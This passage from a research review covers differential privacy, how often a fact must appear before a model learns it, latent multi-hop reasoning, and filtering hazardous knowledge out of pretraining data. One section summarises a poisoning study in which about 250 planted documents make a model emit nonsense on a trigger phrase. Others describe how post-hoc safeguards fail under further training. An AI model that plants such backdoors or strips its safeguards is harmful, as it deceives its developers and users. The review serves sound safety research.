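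Zhang and colleagues worked this out mathematically for small image classifiers. In their model of the data, every image combines a clear signal shared by all images in its class with an irregular pattern that varies from image to image but has some structure typical of the class. A network can classify an ordinary image by the signal, but for an atypical image it may have to rely on patterns memorized from particular training examples.

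In ordinary training, a network can memorize the irregular patterns in highly atypical images, and these patterns can help it tell classes apart. Clipping slows this memorization by shrinking the gradients that carry the patterns, and the privacy noise blurs what the network has stored. With enough noise, the patterns no longer help the network distinguish classes.

Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error for all images and another for atypical ones, and the limit for atypical images rises faster as noise increases. A higher limit does not prove a higher error, so the evidence comes largely from their experiments. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, ordinary training gave nearly the same accuracy for typical and atypical images, but private training at ε = 8 gave markedly lower accuracy for the atypical ones. They did not test language models, though the losses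 on TriviaQA suggest a similar effect there.

This makes it hard for a hospital to decide whether to use DP. The audit by Knolle and colleagues suggests that the patients with the most to gain from DP are often from under-represented groups, but a DP model is also likely to be least accurate for people like them.

### Protecting only known secrets

Much of this downside comes from protecting text that doesn't need it. An alternative is to identify the secrets before training and apply differential privacy only to them.

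Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, do this with a policy function, a rule that marks each token as private or public. In their definition, two datasets count as neighbours only if they differ in private tokens. "My ID is 123" and "My ID is 456" are neighbours, but "Hello there" and "Hi there" are not. Training uses ordinary updates for public tokens and DP-SGD for private ones, and adds noise to the network's running memory of the text whenever that memory contains something private.

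Shi and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia articles, marking every digit as private. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 61 without DP. At nearly the same ε, it was 306 with ordinary DP-SGD and 160 with the selective method. On simulated customer-service conversations, the selective method had only a small advantage, with a perplexity of 10.4 compared with 11.8 for DP-SGD.

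The two values of ε also describe different guarantees, because selective DP guarantees nothing for tokens that the policy marks as public. For example, a policy that marks only digits as private protects the dates of battles in Wikipedia but not a sentence about a cousin's addiction. Shi and colleagues allow for policies that mark whole sentences or health information, but someone has to write a rule that recognises such text.

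Names and numbers are the easiest secrets to label, but labelling and removing them may not be enough to protect the records. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, repeated records were about as easy to predict when direct identifiers were removed before fine-tuning as they were after ordinary fine-tuning.

*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that trains a model on its own files, such as a trading firm that wants a coding assistant for all its staff without revealing one team's algorithms to another. The firm must list its secrets, identify which files contain each one, and define what it means to change only the secret in a file. It also sets a target for each secret. For example, someone with a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing the secret before seeing the model must have at most a 1 in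 1,000 chance afterwards. The method does not hide that a secret exists or which files contain it.

The firm has already decided what is secret, so frequency here affects how much noise is needed rather than what counts as a secret. A secret that appears in many files needs more noise, so the method gives each file a weight between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights to keep as much data as it can while capping the total weight of the files that contain any one secret. It then draws files for training in proportion to their weights and adds enough noise to meet every target.

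Ganesh and colleagues tested this on the abstracts of scientific papers, using 100,000 uncommon words, each found in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts, as stand-ins for secrets. The method needed about an eighth of the noise that DP-SGD on all the data needed to meet the same targets, and its test loss was about 7.5% lower. But the experiment started from a perfect list, and the researchers call defining the secrets and finding the examples that contain them "perhaps the most challenging part" of using the method.

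TRAP, the training method that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose, does not require anyone to label secrets. It turns their two-model measure of memorization into a penalty. A reference model trains on one half of the data, and the main model, training on the other half, pays for every token that it predicts better than the reference does:

loss = −log p + w × max(0, log p − log p_ref − t)

Here p is the main model's probability for the correct token, p_ref is the reference model's, w sets the strength of the penalty, and t is a tolerance, usually zero. The penalty is small for patterns common to both halves, so it falls mainly on the details of particular records.

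On student essays and medical cases, TRAP brought memorization close to the level of a model with no fine-tuning, with little loss in performance. DP reached that level only by losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning. But TRAP has no formal guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. The finished model also learns from only half the data.

TRAP still requires some advance knowledge of which records reveal the same secret, because they all have to be in the same half of the data. If a patient's records fall into both halves, the reference learns the details too and the penalty no longer suppresses them. In the invented corpus, a random split would put the home phone number from the page footers into both halves and leave it unprotected. The lighthouse's step count would be in only one half, so the penalty would suppress it.

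## How often a fact must appear to be learned and recalled

Differential privacy keeps a model from learning most facts that only a few documents state. Ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect, because a model has limited capacity, which goes mainly to what appears often. A developer might therefore hope that a model will never learn dangerous knowledge that is rare in its training data. Whether that hope is justified depends on how often a fact must appear before a model learns it, and on what the model can then recall or work out.

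### Accuracy and document counts

The older evidence comes from trivia questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents were relevant, and over 55% when around 10,000 were.

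Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Of ten relevant documents, then, only three or four may state the fact.

People who could see the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. To check that the documents themselves mattered, Kandpal's team trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The removal made little difference on questions with few, because the first model had mostly got them wrong too.

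Accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B, to do well on questions about these facts. On that forecast, rarity would have kept models from reliably recalling dangerous facts for a long time.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, the following formula gave the best fit to the quality of recall, on a scale from 0 to 1:

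quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. Since 1.48 is about 3.2 times 0.46, multiplying the parameters by 10 improves recall as much as multiplying the works by about 1,600 (10^3.2). The formula explains 60% of the variation, but the study shows only a correlation.

Even so, the rarest topics stayed difficult. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Part of this gap comes from the task, because a model that has to give ten real papers has far more to choose from on climate change. S is also closer to domain share than to fact frequency.

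Citation counts are better evidence about individual facts. Among the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model, so the larger model could recall less-cited papers.

### The threshold frequency

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, offer an explanation of why models miss rare facts. They generated biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer in varied wording. They trained models on a mixture of these biographies and ordinary web text, then tested whether the models could complete sentences about each person.

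A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, recalled almost none of them when they made up a quarter of the text or less. Accuracy began to climb steadily only when they made up more than 30%. Longer training barely helped. When the biographies made up 20% of the text, the model still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times.

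This result may be consistent with Noor and colleagues' finding that email addresses could be extracted after ten copies. Frequency in this experiment means a share of the training data, which more training does not change. Each biography made up 0.2/320,000 of the text, or one part in 1.6 million. An email address with ten copies among roughly 80,000 fine-tuning examples made up about one example in 8,000, and the models that learned it were also much larger.

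Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. A model can store only so much, so each bit of storage should go wherever it lowers the average loss most. Suppose that a fact comes up in a share f of the model's predictions. Storing one bit about it lowers the loss by one bit whenever it comes up, which is f on average. The model could instead use that bit to predict web text, where the loss falls with the model's capacity, M, roughly as

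web loss = C + A × M^(−α)

where C, A and α are constants fitted to the data. One more bit of capacity lowers this loss by αA × M^(−(α+1)). If web text makes up nearly all of the training data, a fact is worth storing only when f is above that value. The threshold frequency therefore follows the law

threshold ∝ M^(−(α+1))

A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in web text, so using additional capacity for web text helps less, and rarer facts become worth storing. Because the biographies all appeared equally often, the model learned either hardly any of them or most of them.

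With an illustrative α of 0.3, ten times the parameters lower the threshold by a factor of

10^1.3 ≈ 20

In the invented corpus, three papers out of a million documents state the laboratory detail. A small model that learns only facts stated in at least 60 documents would not learn it. A model ten times as large, trained on the same corpus, would need only about three documents to learn it.

To test the law, Gu and colleagues mixed 10,000 biographies into web text at widely varying frequencies. The threshold fell as model size to the power of −1.15, so a tenfold increase in size lowers it about fourteenfold. The exponent was fairly close to the −1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text. They also found that, within three families of open models, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects. This was a rougher test because it used Wikipedia page views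 in place of frequency.

Developers usually train larger models on more text, which offsets much of the effect. Suppose that both the model and the corpus grow tenfold while the number of documents on a dangerous subject stays the same. Those documents' share of the corpus falls to a tenth of what it was, and the threshold falls to a twentieth, so the number of documents needed only halves. In practice, a larger corpus is also likely to contain more documents on the subject.

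The threshold applies to how often each fact appears, and a domain's share of the training data can be a misleading guide to that. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues deleted three quarters of them and repeated the rest more often, the model learned 23.5% of the original set, which was nearly all that remained. In another experiment, they added very short summaries of the key facts in Wikipedia biographies without raising the biographies' share of the data, and this increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times. A small technical field is therefore easier to learn if its documents repeat the same key facts, as manuals and review articles often do.

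Real knowledge is less uniform than these biographies, and Gu's team expect different kinds of fact to have different thresholds. Their theory also assumes that the web text contains no information about the facts. If general biology partly implies a laboratory detail, a model may need fewer direct statements to learn it.

A model can forget a fact it has learned. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that were further pretrained on new documents briefly learned facts about common people and places, then lost them. There were also some facts about rare people and places that no model ever learned.

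### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker's success in changing a model's behaviour by adding documents to its training data depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense in response to a particular phrase at every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

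This fits the threshold law better than it first appears to. Souly and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size, so with α at 0.3, the law implies that the largest model should need only about 2.5 times fewer documents than the smallest. In the main experiments they tried 100, 250 and 500 documents, and 100 never worked, so they could easily have missed a difference of that size.

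It is more surprising that 250 documents were enough to poison a model when 3,000 exposures to a biography were not enough for another model to learn it. Model size and share of the training data explain part of the difference. Even the smallest poisoned model had almost nine times as many parameters as the 70-million-parameter model that failed to learn the biographies. The 250 documents also made up about one part in 29,000 of the smallest poisoned model's training data, compared with one part in 1.6 million for each biography in the other model's data.

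The kind of content the model has to learn probably matters too. A distinctive behaviour can be a single rule that every poisoned document illustrates, so it takes up little of the model's capacity and improves its predictions on all of those documents. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million separate details, and learning one person's birthplace does not help the model predict another's. At an illustrative ten bits each, the details would take up 16 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that models store about two bits per parameter, which would give the small model only 140 million bits for everything it learns.

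A working knowledge of virology is more like the biographies than the single rule, because it consists of many facts that do not follow from one another. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model a fact, so their result does not establish how many documents a model needs to learn dangerous knowledge.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model may have learned a fact and still fail to give it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate failures to learn from failures to recall. They counted a fact as encoded, or stored, if a model could supply it after reading the part of the page that came before it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without that text. Two questions kept the fact's original direction,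 such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at a particular club.

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when they answered directly, and still failed on 11% to 12% when they reasoned first by writing out intermediate text.

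Rarity affected recall much more than storage. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least viewed fifth of the pages and the most viewed fifth:

| | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning therefore seems to work mainly by helping a model find what it has already stored.

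The gap between storage and recall may be smaller than it looks, because the two are defined differently. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. The preceding text, about 100 words long, may also help a model guess. The easier standard is arguably more relevant for dangerous knowledge, though, because a person who wants a particular fact may already have related text to put in the prompt, and needs only one wording of the question to work.

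These results are weaker evidence about facts that are truly rare in training data. Page views measure how many people read a page, not training count or fact frequency. Other websites may repeat the facts on a rarely visited page, and developers probably prioritize Wikipedia when choosing training data. A fact from an unpopular page may therefore appear far more often than a detail found in only three virology papers. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of text.

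Still, the high encoding rates suggest Kandpal's forecast was too pessimistic about what models could learn. Gemini 3 Pro stored almost 95% of the facts from the least viewed pages, and no known model has close to a quadrillion parameters.

### How reasoning helps recall

Reasoning can help a model answer questions that involve nothing to work out, such as where a band first played. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions that required several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

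Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of the reasoning's content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to match the original's length. First-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one dataset and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. On the first dataset, accuracy improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

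The rest of the benefit from reasoning seems to come mostly from what Gekhman's team call factual priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the right answer more probable. They extracted these facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the remainder in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. Priming might be especially useful for rare technical details, because textbooks often cover the standard methods around such a detail at length, and a model can write those methods out first.

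The method is unreliable because a model sometimes makes up the related facts, and its final answer is then more likely to be wrong. A correct answer among 100 samples also helps only someone who can recognise it, and a person who could pick out one correct laboratory detail from 99 false ones might not need the model.

### Facts that no document states

A model can sometimes learn a fact that never appears in its training data, if other documents in the data imply it. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in the prompt or the model's output.

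Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five real cities invented names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. A single distance places a city somewhere on a circle, and several distances together fix its position. No training example gave the city's real name, but after about 5,000 examples for each city, the model named it correctly 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning.

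In another task, the models were trained on individual coin flips and had to estimate how often each coin landed heads. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so no single example could reveal the answer. The models' stated estimates were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more weight to the higher figure.

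GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, though both were unreliable on the harder ones. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of that time were unlikely to infer dangerous facts in this way. They also made the task easier by supplying thousands of clean clues in a consistent format, whereas clues in a real corpus would be scattered among irrelevant documents.

Most later tests have used a simpler task, in which two facts appear explicitly in the training data and the model must combine them without writing out any steps. Small models do badly at this. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on biographies of invented people and their friends. The models recalled single facts with about 97% accuracy but almost never gave the correct birthday for a person's friend. Adding combined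 facts to pretraining raised accuracy to as much as 76% on new questions about the people in those examples, but did not improve it for anyone else.

According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the skill barely emerged even in moderately sized models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of the facts was real.

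The largest models have improved considerably. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%. Gemini's results may be somewhat too high, because Greenblatt had no official way to turn off its reasoning and used a workaround.

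*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits in three large open models. With reasoning off, the models combined two remembered facts 37% to 64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time, even though they could recall each fact separately. When the facts were in the prompt, the models combined two every time.

That difference makes written reasoning important for safety. A model that can reason at length can write down two facts and combine them as if the user had supplied both. As long as the model can recall each fact, it no longer matters much that they came from different documents.

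### How far rarity protects

Rarity protects best against tasks that need many rare facts at once. Suppose a procedure depends on ten facts as obscure as those on the least viewed Wikipedia pages, that Gemini 3 Pro has encoded all ten, and that its chances of recalling them are independent. It would recall all ten about 1% of the time without reasoning (0.633¹⁰ ≈ 0.01) and about 16% of the time with reasoning (0.834¹⁰ ≈ 0.16). A gain of 20 percentage points on each fact therefore makes recalling all ten about 16 times as likely.

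The calculation shows how quickly this protection can weaken as recall improves, although the facts in a real procedure are not independent and a skilled user could correct some of the errors. The protection is weaker still for a single dangerous fact, such as the laboratory detail, because one correct answer is enough.

Larger models also make the protection hard to measure in advance. Developers often test a choice of training data on a small model before training a large one. If the small model shows no knowledge of a dangerous subject, the developer may conclude that the corpus contains too little about it to matter. But Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small domain may be almost useless for predicting a larger model's. The same documents could mention a fact too rarely for the small model to learn it but often enough for the larger one.

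## Filtering dangerous knowledge by content

A large model can learn a dangerous fact even when it is rare in the training data, so developers who want to withhold such facts filter text by its content. They usually do this separately from deduplication. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicate text to reduce memorization and separately running automated filters for personal data and sexual content.

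Published tests of filters for dangerous knowledge use proxies for that knowledge. One widely used proxy is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on subjects close to weapons development. Its biology questions cover topics such as virology and bioterrorism, but the experts chose questions whose answers are harmless in themselves.

### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep out dangerous knowledge. Their filter starts with a keyword list and can send doubtful documents to a classifier.

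The filter's list of terms came from 15,231 scientific papers on subjects close to the WMDP biology questions. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper and checked each term for relevance to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues compared these papers with papers on general biology and kept a term only if the risk-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. That left 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.

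The classifier is a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of these were scientific papers, so the researchers added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text. The classifier estimates the probability that a passage contains the unwanted knowledge, and the filter removes a document if any passage scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter could remove a document because of a passage that the classifier rated almost 99% likely to be harmless.

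The main training data consisted of 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text in about 410 million documents. A later stage added 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific writing. The strictest version of the filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main data and 9.36% in the later stage. When the classifier also reviewed the flagged documents, the filter removed only 4.96% of the documents in the later stage.

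The 8.42% figure measures how broad the filter was and gives almost no information about how common hazardous text is. O'Brien and colleagues chose to accept many false alarms so that the filter would miss little. Their list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so two ordinary medical words can exclude a page. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones (its recall). The share of flagged documents that were relevant (its precision) was 58% on one test set and 44% on another.

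The share of documents removed also depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. With the classifier reviewing the main data and the threshold raised to 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of documents, about a ninth as many as the keyword list alone removed. These still included documents about neighbouring subjects, most of which would not help anyone build a weapon.

### What the filtered models lost

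A model can answer many WMDP questions without the knowledge they are meant to test. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested a fill-in version, in which they hid the list of options from the model and checked which answer it gave the highest probability.

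| Filter in main training, then later stage | Multiple choice | Fill-in | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list, then keyword list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, then list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier in both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering brought the fill-in scores down to about chance. On multiple choice, it removed between two fifths and half of the model's advantage over guessing. The average score on four standard tests of general ability barely changed. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model. Running the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

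The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. This resistance matters for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. One of them, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its own processing of dangerous text, but it stopped working after a little further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

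The filtered models had no such resistance when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well if they could read the abstract first. Adding circuit breaking to filtering reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with a helpful abstract. Filtering can keep a fact out of a model's memory, but the model can still read and use what a person or a search tool gives it.

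Filtering also seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour. Two other teams that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs exact information from a small part of the corpus to answer a scientific question, whereas it can be rude or agree to a harmful request without knowing anything precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

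### Measuring likeness to known hazards

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried six ways of detecting this information, including a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, a much larger model that followed written rules, a simple classifier based on pairs of words, and a list of dangerous names.

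Another method used a model's loss, which makes it look like a measure of atypicality. The team prepared a "canary" model that specialised in harmful documents and compared it with an ordinary model. In simplified form,

score = (loss under the ordinary model) − (loss under the canary model)

A high score means that training on harmful text makes the document easier to predict. The expired session code in the invented corpus ranked first for self-influence, but its score here is about zero because it is equally hard for both models to predict, so the two losses cancel.

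The 40% rule for O'Brien's keyword list works in a similar way. It tests whether a term is more common in risk-related papers than in other biology, regardless of how rare the term is on the web. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022), an earlier study of web filtering, applied the idea to whole pages. It trained a model only on adult and harmful text, then sorted web pages by how well the model predicted them, and reports higher precision than with traditional classifiers. Frequency is useful in all these methods because someone has already collected examples of the unwanted text, without which the counts could not separate a dangerous term from an obscure one.

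The Anthropic team compared its methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The large model with written rules scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used it to review what the small model had flagged. Filtering with this pair failed, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data.

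The likely reason is that the test documents were synthetic. The team had no labelled web pages, so it asked a language model to answer harmless science questions and harmful WMDP questions, and used the answers as examples of each kind. Real pages are messier, and a classifier that can separate the two sets of answers may not recognise the same knowledge in a forum post or a scanned manual.

The small fine-tuned model worked better alone. Filtering with it lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because it removes a third of the advantage over guessing:

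(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Filtering caused no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, prose or code. The drop on WMDP is real but small, and the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. It scored 33.7%, well below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology questions by choosing the longest answer. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how much filtering would reduce the knowledge of a model that was strong in the subject.

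### Filtering words instead of documents

These filters keep or discard whole documents, although the unwanted part may be one sentence on a long, harmless page. A model can still learn from such fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English web pages, a few of which happened to include a French phrase. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this example as a reason to filter individual tokens.

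The goal was to withhold medical knowledge from the model while keeping biology. A classifier labels each token as medical or not using the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can mean an infection or malicious software. In the stronger version, the software replaces each medical token with a blank marker and leaves it out of the loss. The rest of the document stays in the training data.

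Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured each filter's effect as an equivalent loss of training computation. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computation. After token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Their performance in other subjects fell little, with a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

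A factor of 7,000 sounds more dramatic than the change in the model's predictions, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, an illustrative value, then 7,000 times the computation multiplies the loss by

7,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.64

So the huge ratio corresponds to a loss about a third lower. That is still a far stronger effect than document filtering had, even though the document classifier had the higher F1 score on its own task, 0.94 against 0.89 for the token classifier. As in the Anthropic experiment, a filter's score on labelled examples was a poor guide to how well it would work in training.

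### How much a small remainder can teach

No classifier catches everything. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier mislabeled 11% of tokens, judged against their reference labels. When they deliberately flipped some of its labels, small increases in this error rate made the filter much less effective, but further increases made little difference once the rate was high.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern with languages in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to withhold the Spanish. The filter's effect fell quickly once some Spanish got through. Even a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish would have left about seven million tokens, roughly seventy books' worth.

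How much a model learns from the documents a filter misses depends on their content as well as their number. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents on a dangerous subject, and a filter with 98% recall leaves 2,000. If those 2,000 documents repeat the same ten facts, each fact appears 200 times on average, and a large model may well learn it. If they contain 2,000 unrelated facts, most will probably appear too rarely for the model to learn. The Deep Ignorance filter presumably missed some relevant documents too, yet the models scored near chance on fill-in questions. A much larger model might have learned more from the same documents.

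Some evidence seems to point the other way. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same in models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. But both teams measured the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size, and that gap can widen while the filtered model keeps improving. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, filtering slowed improvement but did not stop it. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it.

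These models had at most three billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

Some text may also teach a subject without appearing to belong to it. O'Brien and colleagues found a possible example when they had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information and added the results to the training data, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to learn. The false papers gave no clear extra protection, and fine-tuning the filtered models on them often raised their scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the papers familiarised the models with the subject's concepts, which helped them pick plausible answers.

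Developers can respond to imperfect labels by filtering more aggressively. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if it removes almost anything suspicious, because a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. However, the model then performs worse on everything else. Shilov and colleagues instead let documents labelled as unwanted change only a small reserved part of the model during training, which the developer deletes at the end. In their experiment, most of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish also ended up in the reserved part. The rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000. On Wikipedia, the method required about 5% more computation.

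### What a frequency filter would do instead

A developer could not have solved O'Brien's task by ranking documents by frequency alone, because the corpus had already been deduplicated and almost every document occurred once.

Suppose the developer breaks the tie at random and removes 8.42% of documents, as many as the keyword list did. Suppose also that the share of relevant documents is the 0.94% that the filter removed at the higher threshold, or about 3.9 million out of 410 million. If the keyword list has 98% recall, it leaves about 77,000 relevant documents, while the random rule leaves 3.5 million. To match the list's recall, the random rule would have to discard 98% of the corpus.

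Fact frequency might do better than chance, since people sometimes keep dangerous knowledge secret. But even if the rule were three times as likely to remove a relevant document as an average one, it would catch only about a quarter of the relevant documents and leave 2.9 million. These figures probably overstate how well the keyword list works, because the test documents were mostly scientific papers and the list may miss more on the open web. The gap between the two methods is large enough that this would hardly matter.

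Each kind of filter also has its own characteristic mistakes:

| Rule | Hazardous text it keeps | Harmless text it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove passages that occur once | Instructions copied across many websites | Almost the whole corpus |
| Remove facts in fewer than ten documents | A poison described in thousands of manuals | The number of steps in a demolished lighthouse |
| Remove the least typical text | A laboratory detail in an ordinary methods section | A line of Japanese in an English corpus |
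| Keyword list | A description that avoids the listed terms | A news report about vaccines |
| Trained classifier | A kind of document missing from its training examples | Legitimate research close to the dangerous subject |

A developer can reduce the mistakes in the last two rows by reading a sample of what the filter kept and removed, then adding terms or labelled examples. Better counting would not fix the mistakes in the other rows. Even with a perfect count, the rule would keep descriptions of the poison because they appear in thousands of manuals.

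A domain's share of the training data could separate virology from other subjects, which might work quite well for WMDP. But measuring that share already requires a content classifier, and the developer would still need a reason other than a small share to remove virology instead of beekeeping.

### Harmless text that word lists remove

Content filters can do harm of their own, and the best-known case is the word list behind C4. The dataset's makers excluded any page containing a word from a list originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

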